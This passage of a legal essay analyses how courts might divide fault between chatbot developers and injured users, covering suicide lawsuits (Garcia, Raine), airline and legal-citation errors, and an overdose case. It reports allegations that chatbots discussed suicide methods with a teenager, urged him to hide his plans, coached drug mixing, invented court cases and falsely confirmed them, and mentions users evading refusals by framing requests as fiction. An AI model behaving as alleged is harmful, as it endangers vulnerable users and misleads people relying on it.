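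The cut-off also affects whom a developer wants to blame. Suppose a pharmacist carelessly overlooked the user's missed refills and could have brought her risk back down to 1%. As in the earlier example with a parent, adding the pharmacist lowers the developer's Shapley share from 39% to 25% and the user's from 61% to 36%. In Florida, that would take the user below the cut-off, and the developer would owe $25,000 instead of nothing. A defendant there must plead and prove the fault of anyone who is not a party to the case, so the developer could choose not to mention the pharmacist, and the user's lawyer would have good reason to sue the pharmacist.

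### What the percentage measures

The Restatement (Third) lists two factors for assigning percentages of responsibility. One is the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware the party was of the risk and whether it intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The Restatement has no formula for combining them.

According to *Tomkins v Royal Mail Group plc 2005*, a case summary from the LCCSA (a solicitors' association), an English court first assesses how much each party contributed to causing the harm. It then decides what division is "just and equitable" in light of that assessment, but isn't bound by it. The court considers how far the defendant fell short of reasonable care only at this second stage.

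This is close to the weighted Shapley value, except that the Shapley limits are fixed. In the drug example, an English judge could put more than 74% of the blame on the developer if it had ignored a hundred complaints about the same reply.

The user's share of the blame depends largely on what she knew. A nurse who had seen patients have seizures after stopping this drug would deserve a larger share than someone who knew only what the chatbot had told her. If the chatbot's reply persuaded the user that she didn't need a doctor, counting her trust as fault would reward the developer for having a persuasive product. That argument fails if her pharmacist had warned her twice that week and she preferred the chatbot's answer.

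### Comparing carelessness with a defect

In a strict product liability claim, the developer may not have been careless, so it is unclear what a jury should compare with the user's carelessness. The Supreme Court of California addressed this problem in *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal fence on a Los Angeles freeway, the driver's door flew open, and he was thrown out and killed. His family blamed the design of the door latch. General Motors presented evidence that he was drunk and had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock.

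The judges extended comparative fault to strict product liability. They accepted that a jury in such a case does not really compare two faults, and thought "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" described the task better. They reversed the verdict for General Motors because the jurors might have treated Daly's carelessness as a complete defence.

The judges disagreed with critics who argued that jurors cannot compare carelessness with a defect. They said courts had done something similar for decades in maritime cases, where a shipowner is strictly liable for an unseaworthy ship but an injured sailor's negligence reduces the award. On a verdict form they described from those cases, jurors say whether the ship's condition was a cause, then whether the sailor's negligence was one, and then give the sailor's percentage. Jurors assess the total damages separately, and the judge subtracts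 the sailor's share.

If a developer wasn't negligent, there is no carelessness to weigh, so causal contribution is the most natural thing to compare. The Shapley value might therefore be more useful in a product case than in a negligence case, though the *Daly* court left the details to trial judges.

The judges also thought that manufacturers would try just as hard to build safe products if users' carelessness reduced awards, because a manufacturer can't assume that the person its product injures will be at fault. This reasoning is less convincing for chatbots. In the drug example, 94% of the injuries that follow an unsafe reply (12 of every 12.8) happen to people who acted alone. If courts treat acting alone as fault, a developer can expect to pay reduced damages on nearly every claim. If they also follow the 61% figure, a developer in Florida would pay for hardly any of these injuries.

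Whether merely acting on a chatbot's reply counts as fault therefore affects a developer's incentives more than the exact percentage by which the award is reduced. Courts could reasonably treat following a confident and specific reply as ordinary behaviour, and find fault only with users who had a clear reason to doubt it.

### Misuse

A user's carelessness reduces an award, but misuse can defeat the claim, because a manufacturer is not responsible for injuries from uses of its product that it could not have foreseen. Developers therefore have good reason to describe a user's conduct as misuse, as OpenAI has done in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine.

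The argument would be weak in the drug example. People often ask chatbots about medicines, and a company that trains its model to answer such questions can hardly call them unforeseeable. Forbidding the questions in the terms of service would not help much, because banning a use shows that the company foresaw it. Spending an evening disguising a request as fiction to get around a refusal is closer to misuse. But if the trick is well known, a developer should expect it, and the user's persistence is better treated as contributory fault.

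In *Daly*, General Motors had included a warning in the Opel's manual to wear seat belts and lock the doors, but the judges still refused to let a failure to use safety equipment become a complete defence under another name. A chatbot's notice telling users to check important answers should have no greater effect. It may increase the user's share of the blame, but it does not turn an ordinary question into misuse.

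European law is more explicit. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new product liability law, counts some misuse as foreseeable use. Its preamble gives the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. It adds that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

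### Children

Courts do not expect a child to be as careful as an adult. In the English case *Gough v Thorne* (1966), summarised on the case-law site Swarb's page for *Crossley v Rawlinson*, Lord Justice Salmon asked what an ordinary 13-year-old would have done, meaning neither "a paragon of prudence" nor "a scatter-brained child". Younger children can still be partly at fault. In the Scottish case *McCluskey v Wallace* (1998), a 10-year-old crossed a road without checking properly for traffic, and a driver who wasn't paying attention hit her. The appeal judges upheld a finding that she was 20% to blame.

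Whether a child was at fault for relying on a chatbot depends on what an ordinary child of that age understands about chatbots. Most 10-year-olds have heard many times that cars are dangerous, but an ordinary 13-year-old who knows not to take a stranger's pills may not know that a fluent and friendly reply can be wrong. Children may become more sceptical as they learn about chatbots, which would raise the standard. A developer that presents its chatbot as a trusted companion would have a weak argument that a child was at fault for trusting it.

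### Suicide and impaired judgement

Adults whose illness impairs their judgement are harder to assess, because the impairment varies in degree. Two decisions of the House of Lords, then the highest British court, set out the range.

In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, the police were holding Martin Lynch, whom they knew to be a suicide risk. A doctor had told them to observe him frequently. They carelessly left him an opportunity to kill himself, and he did. According to O'Hanlon (1999), in *Wednesday Law Report*, the trial judge put Lynch's share of responsibility at 100%, the Court of Appeal awarded the claimant the full £8,690, and the House of Lords halved that award.

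The police argued that Lynch's own decision was the real cause. Lord Hoffmann replied that this argument contradicted their duty to guard against that very decision. But he thought Lynch, whom the courts treated as of sound mind, was also responsible for his own life. Both causes had contributed, so he divided responsibility equally. To reach this result, the Lords had to read "fault" in the British statute to include deliberate as well as careless acts, according to isurv's *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*.

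In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008), the employer had caused Mr Corr's illness. He suffered a severe injury at work, became deeply depressed and killed himself. Lord Bingham said that this was not "a voluntary, informed decision", because the depression had impaired Mr Corr's capacity to make reasoned judgements about his future. The Lords upheld his widow's claim without reducing her damages, as Inner Temple Library's *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008) records.

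The House of Lords made no deduction in *Corr v IBC*, but the judges were divided (Oliphant 2008). Lord Scott would have deducted 20%. Lords Bingham and Walker would have deducted nothing in any event. Lords Mance and Neuberger thought a deduction possible in principle, and made none only because the lower courts had not heard full argument on the point. *Corr* is therefore weaker authority for making no deduction than its result suggests.

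Oliphant also objects to Lord Bingham's decision to put Mr Corr's share at 0%. If Mr Corr was not to blame, there was no fault to divide and no reason to assign percentages. The same applies to the Shapley calculation. If illness removed a user's ability to choose, her conduct should be treated as part of the background, as should the conduct of a user whom no doctor would see for months.

Lord Neuberger described a spectrum from sound to unsound mind, on which a court must judge how far the illness had overridden the person's autonomy. The reduction at the sound-mind end is up to 50%, according to Clyde & Co's *Can there be contributory negligence in suicide cases?* (2019).

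A later trial judge applied this approach to the death of John Jones, a barrister whose family sued his psychiatrist. The claim failed because the judge was not satisfied that the psychiatrist's breaches had caused the death. But the Court of Appeal's *Misa Zgonec-Rozej & Ors v Dr Stephen Pereira* (2025) recounts that the judge would otherwise have reduced the award by 25%. Jones was very unwell, but in his last days he talked rationally with his family and hospital staff and was trying to plan for the future. The judge compared the 25% with Lord Scott's 20%, noting that the employer in *Corr* had caused the depression, while the psychiatrist was accused of failing to treat existing depression.

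On appeal, the family's lawyers argued that a defendant who alleges fault must prove that the person was mentally able to make an informed choice. That test would be hard to meet. Rational conversation alone should not satisfy it, because people can discuss next week's plans sensibly while an illness distorts their view of whether to live.

The distinction between causing an illness and failing to treat it would matter for chatbots too. A user who was severely depressed before she opened the app resembles Jones. If months of conversation made her depressed, or isolated her from people who might have helped, her case is closer to Corr's. The chat log may show her decline, but it would be difficult to separate the chatbot's effect from the course the illness would have taken anyway.

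Some American courts allow no reduction when the defendant's duty was to prevent the very act that caused the harm. New Jersey's Supreme Court took this view in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), which concerned a hospital patient known to be at risk of harming herself. On this view, a hospital can't take charge of a patient because she may hurt herself and then blame her for doing so. Not every court agrees. In *Green*, the California case about a rehabilitation centre, the jury put 35% of the fault on the man who died.

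The no-reduction rule is persuasive when the duty exists because of the person's illness. To extend the rule to chatbots, a court would have to find that the developer had taken on a comparable duty to protect the user from herself. The case for such a duty is stronger when a developer detects a crisis and continues the conversation than when its product answers a single question.

### When someone else can't pay

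The user bears her own share of the loss. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, she can collect everything except her own share from any one defendant, which must then seek contributions from the others. The choice between these rules matters most when a defendant is bankrupt, because under several liability the user may also have to bear that defendant's share.

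Florida's statute imposes several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. California kept joint and several liability after *Li*, but its voters limited it in 1986. One defendant in California may still have to pay all the defendants' shares of economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own percentage of non-economic losses, such as pain or grief.

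The European directive protects the injured person more. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage also does not reduce a company's liability to the injured person. The company can still try to recover money from the third party under national law.

Suppose a clinic also treated the user carelessly and has since gone bankrupt. A court puts 20% of the fault on her, 30% on the developer and 50% on the clinic. Her economic loss is $60,000 and her non-economic loss is $40,000. The table shows what the developer pays, assuming for the European row that the court deducts her 20% share and that national law compensates both kinds of loss.

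| | Economic loss | Non-economic loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $18,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| California | $48,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| EU directive | $48,000 | $32,000 | $80,000 |

The developer's share of the fault is 30% in every row. A developer could not work out from its share alone what an unsafe reply would cost it.

### The victim's fault in European law

Article 13 treats the injured person's own fault differently from a third party's. It allows a court to reduce the company's liability, or remove it entirely, if the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom she is responsible, also caused the damage. It sets no percentages or cut-off, so national courts will have to decide how far a given degree of carelessness reduces liability.

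The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. That example has little bearing on a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer installs the updates. A dispute over a chatbot is more likely to be about what the user asked and what she did with the answer.

The distinction between the victim and a third party could matter a great deal in a case about a teenager. A parent who overlooked the untouched tablets appears to be a third party to the teenager's claim, because a child is not responsible for a parent. The parent's inattention, which received a 39% share in the Shapley example, would then not reduce what the developer owes the teenager. If the parents claimed for their own loss, the developer could argue that they were injured persons at fault. When a user attacks someone else,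 the user is the third party, so the user's guilt would not reduce the victim's claim against a developer whose product was defective.

These rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers AI systems, including those supplied through the cloud, but its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer may argue that an unsafe reply is only information, like a passage in an e-book. The injured user would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply. She could cite another part of the preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Her answer seems better, because otherwise the directive would cover chatbots but hardly any of the harm they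 cause.

### How jurors reach a number

In American trials, jurors usually choose the percentages of fault. One mock juror in the experiment described earlier raised the victim's share by 15 points once the AI could no longer be blamed. In California, that would reduce the victim's award by $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

The verdict form may distort what jurors think. Percentages on the form must add up to 100%, but Chockler and Halpern's scores need not. A version of those scores predicted people's ratings in the triangle-counting experiments. A juror who considers both parties fully responsible must still divide the blame, and may well write 50% for each. The user then recovers $50,000 in California and Florida, but nothing in a state that bars claimants whose fault equals the defendant's.

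The share of blame jurors assign to the user also depends on who else they are considering, since participants in the earlier causality experiment attributed less to the user when they considered the developer's role. A Florida claimant whose share is likely to be near 50% therefore has a strong reason to spend much of the trial on how the company built and tested its model. However, the experiment's participants were rating causes, not dividing damages under a judge's instructions.

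Because juries vary, a claim near the cut-off is worth much less than its average percentage suggests. Suppose the percentages of fault that different juries would assign to the user in the same case follow a normal distribution, with an average of 47% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. About two-thirds of juries would choose a figure between 39% and 55%, and about 35% would go above 50%. The average award on a $100,000 loss would be $53,000 in California but about $37,000 in Florida. If the juries averaged 61% with the same spread, the average award would be $39,000 in California and about $4,500 in Florida. A lawyer paid a share of the award might not take the Florida case.

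## Cases of suicide: Garcia and Raine

The two best-known American lawsuits over suicides after conversations with a chatbot both concern teenage boys. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants were close to settling by early 2026. *Raine v. OpenAI* is pending. No jury has divided fault in either case, so most of what is publicly known about the boys' conversations comes from the two sides' allegations.

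### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A 14-year-old boy died by suicide less than a year after he began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI-generated characters that imitate human mannerisms. His mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the app. She alleges that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined significantly, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

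On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go forward, including strict product liability and negligence. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In July she denied a request to appeal the ruling early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

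Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was a service and not a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's conclusion that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would presumably count as a defect in the app, and a character's gloomy philosophy as an idea or expression within it. A character's habit of agreeing with everything is harder to classify, because the company designs it but it reaches the user as words.

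This distinction also affects the counterfactual test. If the wrong is a design defect, the baseline is the same app without the defect but with its ideas unchanged. Garcia would have had to show that her son would probably have lived if he had used that version.

Conway also wrote that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This resembles a but-for finding, although she was assuming the allegations were true and addressed only whether the design led to the conversations. She left for later whether the conversations led to the death, which is harder to prove.

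The case would also have tested how to count the parties on the developer's side. Tech Justice Law Project, which helped to represent Garcia, reports that Google remained a defendant because she had adequately alleged that it gave the app significant help and knew of its dangers. The app's two founders also remained defendants. Under the Shapley value, the boy's share of the blame could have depended on whether an analyst counted the developer, Google and the two founders as one contributor or four.

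In January 2026, news broke that the defendants might settle. Calvert, writing in mid-February, still described the settlement as likely and gave no terms. He pointed out that settlements would leave the main legal questions open, including causation. They also reveal little about blame, because a company may settle to avoid the cost, publicity and risk of a trial, and the sum can't be converted into a percentage of fault.

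### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI answers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they alleged that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but not to stop conversations about self-harm.

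Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives a fuller account. It alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By late autumn he was telling it about suicidal thoughts, and by January 2025 it was discussing methods with him. He once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

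The Raines also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

| Period | OpenAI's rule, as alleged | Adam's use, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to May 2024 | Refuse outright | None |
| May 2024 to February 2025 | Let users "feel heard and understood", never "change or quit the conversation", and do not encourage or enable self-harm | Schoolwork from September, talk of suicide by late autumn, a few dozen chats a day in January |
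| From 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer "disallowed content"; take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm | More than 300 chats a day by April |

The Raine family calls the May 2024 instructions contradictory, because they required ChatGPT to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. But a trained crisis counsellor does much the same, so the instructions could be defensible in principle. The harder question for OpenAI is whether it had good reason to think its model could do a counsellor's job.

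In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and points to risk factors that Adam had before he used it. It also pleads misuse and comparative fault. Calvert quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT refused many of Adam's queries about self-harm and "repeatedly (more than 100 times)" directed him to crisis hotlines or people he trusted. OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

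The referrals help both sides. They are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but also that ChatGPT detected danger more than 100 times and the conversations still went on. How much weight they deserve depends on what else ChatGPT told Adam at the time, because a referral is a weak warning if a full answer to the same question follows it.

### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases under the number JCCP 5431 so that a single judge could manage them. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over.

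The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that five of the eight cases in the original request involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four relied on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets claimants use the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness. The lawyers who made the request cited California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. Proving a breach of that law would help a family show fault, but the family would still have to prove that the breach caused the death.

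Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, appointed the claimants' lead lawyers in August and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay", as quoted in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). As in *Garcia*, a central dispute is whether the chatbot is a product or a service. If OpenAI wins on this point, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but could still pursue negligence. In early December 2026, neither a ruling on causation nor a trial date was publicly known.

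One of the newer cases shows how hard it will be to prove causation. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Habib told the broadcaster the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count is evidence of what Mathias read, but it can't show what he would have thought or done without reading it.

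A federal judge has declined to pause another suit, over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, mainly for allegedly misleading the public about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A court could decide much of the states' case from what OpenAI told its customers, without dividing blame for any particular death between the company and a user.

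### Three baselines for the counterfactual test

OpenAI denies causation, so the Raines have to show that Adam would probably not have died if OpenAI had acted differently. That comparison depends on which alternative conduct is used as the baseline.

OpenAI's evidence of Adam's earlier risk factors matters most if we compare what happened with a life in which he never used ChatGPT. Making that comparison would require his medical and school records, the memories of people who knew him, and some account of where else he would have turned. A forum or another company's chatbot might have given him the same information, though perhaps not the same companionship. Earlier risk factors alone would not prove that he would have died anyway, since most people who have them do not die by suicide.

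This baseline also doesn't fit most of what the Raines allege. They object mainly to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, and Ayanian describes their theory that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Wright and Puppe require that the wrongful aspect of the conduct caused the harm, so the baseline would be a safer ChatGPT. For the failure-to-warn claims, it would be a ChatGPT with an adequate warning, and the evidence would include what Adam's parents would have done after reading that warning.

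**The earlier rules.** An earlier rulebook has the advantage that OpenAI wrote it, so the company can hardly argue that nobody had thought of a stricter policy. There are two earlier rulebooks, and the choice between them matters because the February 2025 change can only explain what happened afterwards. By the family's account, Adam was talking about suicide in late 2024, and ChatGPT was discussing methods by January. To blame those conversations on a loosened rule, the Raines have to go back to the policy of outright refusal. OpenAI replaced that policy about four months before Adam started using ChatGPT, so there is no record of how he would have responded to it.

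For the February change, the Raines at least give figures from before and after. They allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory, but his distress may have been growing for other reasons, and a more distressed user may talk to a chatbot more. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also rose tenfold, so the proportion of messages about self-harm may have hardly changed. That would be better evidence that he was becoming dependent on ChatGPT than that the new rule steered him towards the subject.

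A change in the rulebook doesn't change a model until the developer trains it on the new rules or adds them to its instructions. The Raines therefore need to know which version of the model answered Adam on each date and what OpenAI had done to it by then. An expert with stored copies of the earlier versions could give each one Adam's messages and count how often it refused, repeating the test because replies vary. The test would be most informative for the first reply that differed from the log, because Adam's later messages followed the original reply.

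The Raines' allegation about copyrighted material suggests that OpenAI could have built a model that ends the conversation. OpenAI's detection records would show when its systems recognised a danger and how often they raised false alarms. It would be much harder to find evidence of the effect on Adam, who might have told someone, opened a new chat or gone to a competitor. Ending the conversation could also leave a person alone at the worst moment, which is a reason for a rule against it. The Raines also say OpenAI could have ended the conversation and alerted a human reviewer. That would be a different baseline, and it would probably protect the user more but intrude more on their privacy.

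For one alleged exchange, the counterfactual changes only a single reply. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans, a sound reply would have encouraged him to let someone know. The remaining causal questions are whether he would have followed that advice and whether his family would have noticed and acted. In Wright's terms, the alleged reply contributed to the death if it made a protective process fail. The log could show when the exchange took place, and the family could testify about what they would have done. This is easier to investigate than how months of his life would have gone under different rules, though a jury would still have to decide whether the family's intervention would probably have prevented his death.

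Statistics about other users are unlikely to settle the matter. Nobody could ethically run an experiment that assigned unsafe replies to people in crisis. OpenAI could compare its users before and after a rule change, but chat logs seldom record deaths. Even with good data, the formula for the probability of necessity would give a figure below 50% if the death rate had risen but less than doubled. The Raines would then need evidence about Adam himself to show that the true figure was higher.

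### The Shapley value with four unknown risks

To calculate Shapley shares, an analyst needs the risk of death in each of four situations. One could define them by whether ChatGPT's replies were sound and whether Adam confided in another person:

- *b*: sound replies, and he confides in someone
- *m*: unsafe replies, and he confides in someone
- *u*: sound replies, and he confides in nobody
- *r*: unsafe replies, and he confides in nobody

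With equal weights, the model's share of the added risk is

[(m − b) + (r − u)] / [2(r − b)]

All four risks are unknown. Even if the family's account is right and the last situation is close to what happened, we cannot tell from a single death how likely it was. The other three situations did not happen. A percentage calculated from made-up values would not be evidence about Adam.

The formula does show which facts would matter. The model's share is larger if unsafe replies were dangerous even when he had someone to talk to (a higher *m*), and smaller if isolation was dangerous even with sound replies (a higher *u*).

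If Adam's earlier risk factors raised all four risks by the same amount, the model's share would not change, because the formula contains only differences between risks. But the background risk would be larger, so the two parties' conduct would explain less of the total. The model's share would fall if the risk factors meant that he would have been in nearly as much danger with sound replies. OpenAI therefore needs evidence not only that Adam was vulnerable, but that sound replies would have made little difference to someone as vulnerable as he was.

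The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family. If so, he might have confided in someone after sound replies, and *u* would fall to the level of *b*. The model's share would then be

½ + (m − b) / [2(r − b)]

This is at least half for any user whose isolation the chatbot caused, provided that unsafe replies never lower the risk. Anyone reading the chat log can check whether ChatGPT discouraged Raine from talking to other people, but those who knew him would have to judge whether he would otherwise have talked to them.

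These shares apply only if Adam was at fault. If he was not, the model is responsible for everything that the unsafe replies added.

### Applying the suicide rule

Under *Tate v. Canonica*, California's rule depends first on whether the defendant meant to cause serious distress. The Raines accuse OpenAI of deliberate design choices, but making such choices is different from intending to distress users. None of their seven claims is for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, so they will probably have to rely on the rules for careless defendants.

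The Raines would need two kinds of evidence to use the uncontrollable-impulse exception: psychiatric evidence that ChatGPT made Adam mentally ill, or at least made an existing illness much worse, and evidence of his state of mind when he died. The exception for defendants with a special duty only partly fits their case. They say that ChatGPT had become Adam's "confidant and therapist", but OpenAI had not taken him into its care.

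If *Green* applies, the family is better placed on foreseeability. Adam had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, and the family alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline. OpenAI's defence may even help them, because the company can't easily argue both that it pointed him towards help more than 100 times and that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

The risk standard in the Restatement (Third) supports the same conclusion. A developer writes rules for conversations about self-harm because those conversations can end in suicide. If OpenAI was careless when it loosened them, Adam's death was the kind of harm that made the change careless. OpenAI's better argument is probably that he would have died under the stricter rules too, so the change was not a factual cause of his death. The product claims are harder to predict because *Tate* concerned intentional and careless conduct,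 not strict liability.

### Could a 16-year-old in crisis be at fault?

A California jury would compare Adam with a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience. Under the Restatement (Third), juries generally disregard mental illness when deciding whether an adult was careless, but can consider it for a child. On that approach, the jury could take Adam's crisis into account as well as his age.

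OpenAI might argue that Adam Raine was at fault for the suicide itself, for not following the referrals or for any attempts to get around refusals. The shares of fault assigned in *Reeves* and *Green* concerned adults and do not transfer easily to a 16-year-old in crisis. It is also doubtful that ignoring a referral was careless, because suicidal people often withdraw from help, and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to hide the signs. His conduct was closer to fault if he understood the danger, could have sought help and instead used deception to get around the safeguards. A jury would need evidence of his mental state to decide that.

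The terms of use add little to the company's defence. A user can break a contract without being careless, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts anyway. The requirement of a parent's permission exists largely to protect children, and a court that counted its breach against a child would let the company use that protection as a defence.

People in crisis are the least able to follow the ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, and OpenAI was allegedly instructing ChatGPT to stay in those conversations. A user would reasonably learn what was allowed from how ChatGPT behaved, not from terms that few people read. A breach of the terms might still be relevant if it showed that Adam knew of a specific danger. But a breach alone does not make his death the result of misuse, since OpenAI had written instructions for the conversations that it says its terms prohibited.

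The Raines are suing both for their own loss and on Adam's behalf. Any fault on Adam's part would reduce both awards. If OpenAI proved that his parents were careless, their carelessness could reduce the award for their own loss, but it would not count as Adam's fault. They would respond in part with the allegation that ChatGPT urged him to keep his plans from them.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it would say about *Raine* | What it lacks |
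|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, no chatbot | ChatGPT was a cause if Adam would probably have lived without it | Evidence of how his earlier troubles would have developed and where else he would have turned |
| Counterfactual, earlier rules | The loosened rules were a cause if he would probably have lived under the stricter ones | The model versions he used, stored earlier versions and his likely response to a refusal |
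| Counterfactual, conversation ended | Continuing to talk was a cause if stopping would probably have saved him | Detection records and evidence of what he would have done next |
| Shapley value | The model's share rises if unsafe replies were dangerous even with other support, or if ChatGPT caused his isolation | All four risks, and a prior decision on whether he was at fault |
| Proximate cause | His disclosures make foreseeability the family's most promising route | A ruling that *Green* applies to chatbots, and psychiatric evidence for the uncontrollable-impulse exception |
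| Contributory fault | His age and crisis favour a small reduction or none, and breaking the terms of use adds little | Evidence of his mental state and of what he understood about the danger |

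## Cases of wrong advice and false information

People who ask a chatbot about a refund or a medicine usually mean no harm, so if they act on a wrong answer, the main dispute is whether they were careless to rely on it. No court has yet decided that question for medical advice from a chatbot, but there are rulings about a customer who trusted an airline's chatbot and lawyers who trusted ChatGPT.

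### A customer and an unread page

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. It suggested that customers could apply for the airline's bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Employees later told Moffatt that Air Canada didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable.

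According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the real policy, but Moffatt didn't open it. Either a correct answer or reading the page would probably have led Moffatt to apply before flying. Both the airline's error and the customer's omission therefore seem to pass the but-for test.

The tribunal still made no deduction. Business Law Today reports that the tribunal held that a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees. Not reading the page was a cause of the loss but not a fault, so there was no blame to divide between the consumer and the company.

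*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It also gives little guidance on disclaimers, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them (passage quoted in Daly, 2024).

### Lawyers and invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline. ChatGPT invented several court decisions, and a colleague signed the filing that cited them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he found bad faith, partly because the lawyers stood by the cases after the airline and the court had questioned them.

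Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs containing false material generated by chatbots. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were false. He said he had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not known that it would invent material. The judges refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the false quotations either.

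These lawyers had a professional duty that Moffatt did not. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches that they have made reasonable inquiries, and the court and the opposing side depend on that. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer is not a reasonable inquiry. The lawyers also chose the tool themselves, whereas Air Canada provided its chatbot to answer customers' questions about the airline's rules. Only Moffatt lost money by trusting that chatbot, while the lawyers wasted other people's time and put their clients' cases at risk.

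Castel's sanction also punished lawyers for misleading a court, whereas damages would have compensated someone for a loss. OpenAI was not a party, and he did not have to decide how much ChatGPT had contributed. If the passenger had lost his claim because of an invented case, he could have sued his lawyers for malpractice, and they might have sought a contribution from OpenAI, leaving a court to divide the loss between them.

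A patient who follows a chatbot's medical advice is closer to Moffatt, because she has no professional duty to verify the answer and the injury is her own. But OpenAI is not an authority on epilepsy drugs in the way Air Canada was on its own fares. Asking a doctor is also a more obvious precaution than comparing two pages of one website.

The legal effect of a user's careless reliance also depends on the type of claim. Moffatt's was in effect a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which fails if the reliance was unreasonable. In a California negligence or product liability claim, the user's carelessness only reduces the award.

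### A student's overdose

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. Their lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT coached him to combine kratom and Xanax on the day he died and never recommended medical help.

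One of the lawyers adds that ChatGPT did not give even a basic warning that the mixture could be fatal, but the complaint seems less absolute. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* reports that the parents allege ChatGPT warned their son about mixing drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids, but also told him that Xanax could "smooth out" his high. A jury would have to decide how a reasonable 19-year-old would understand a general warning followed by specific encouragement.

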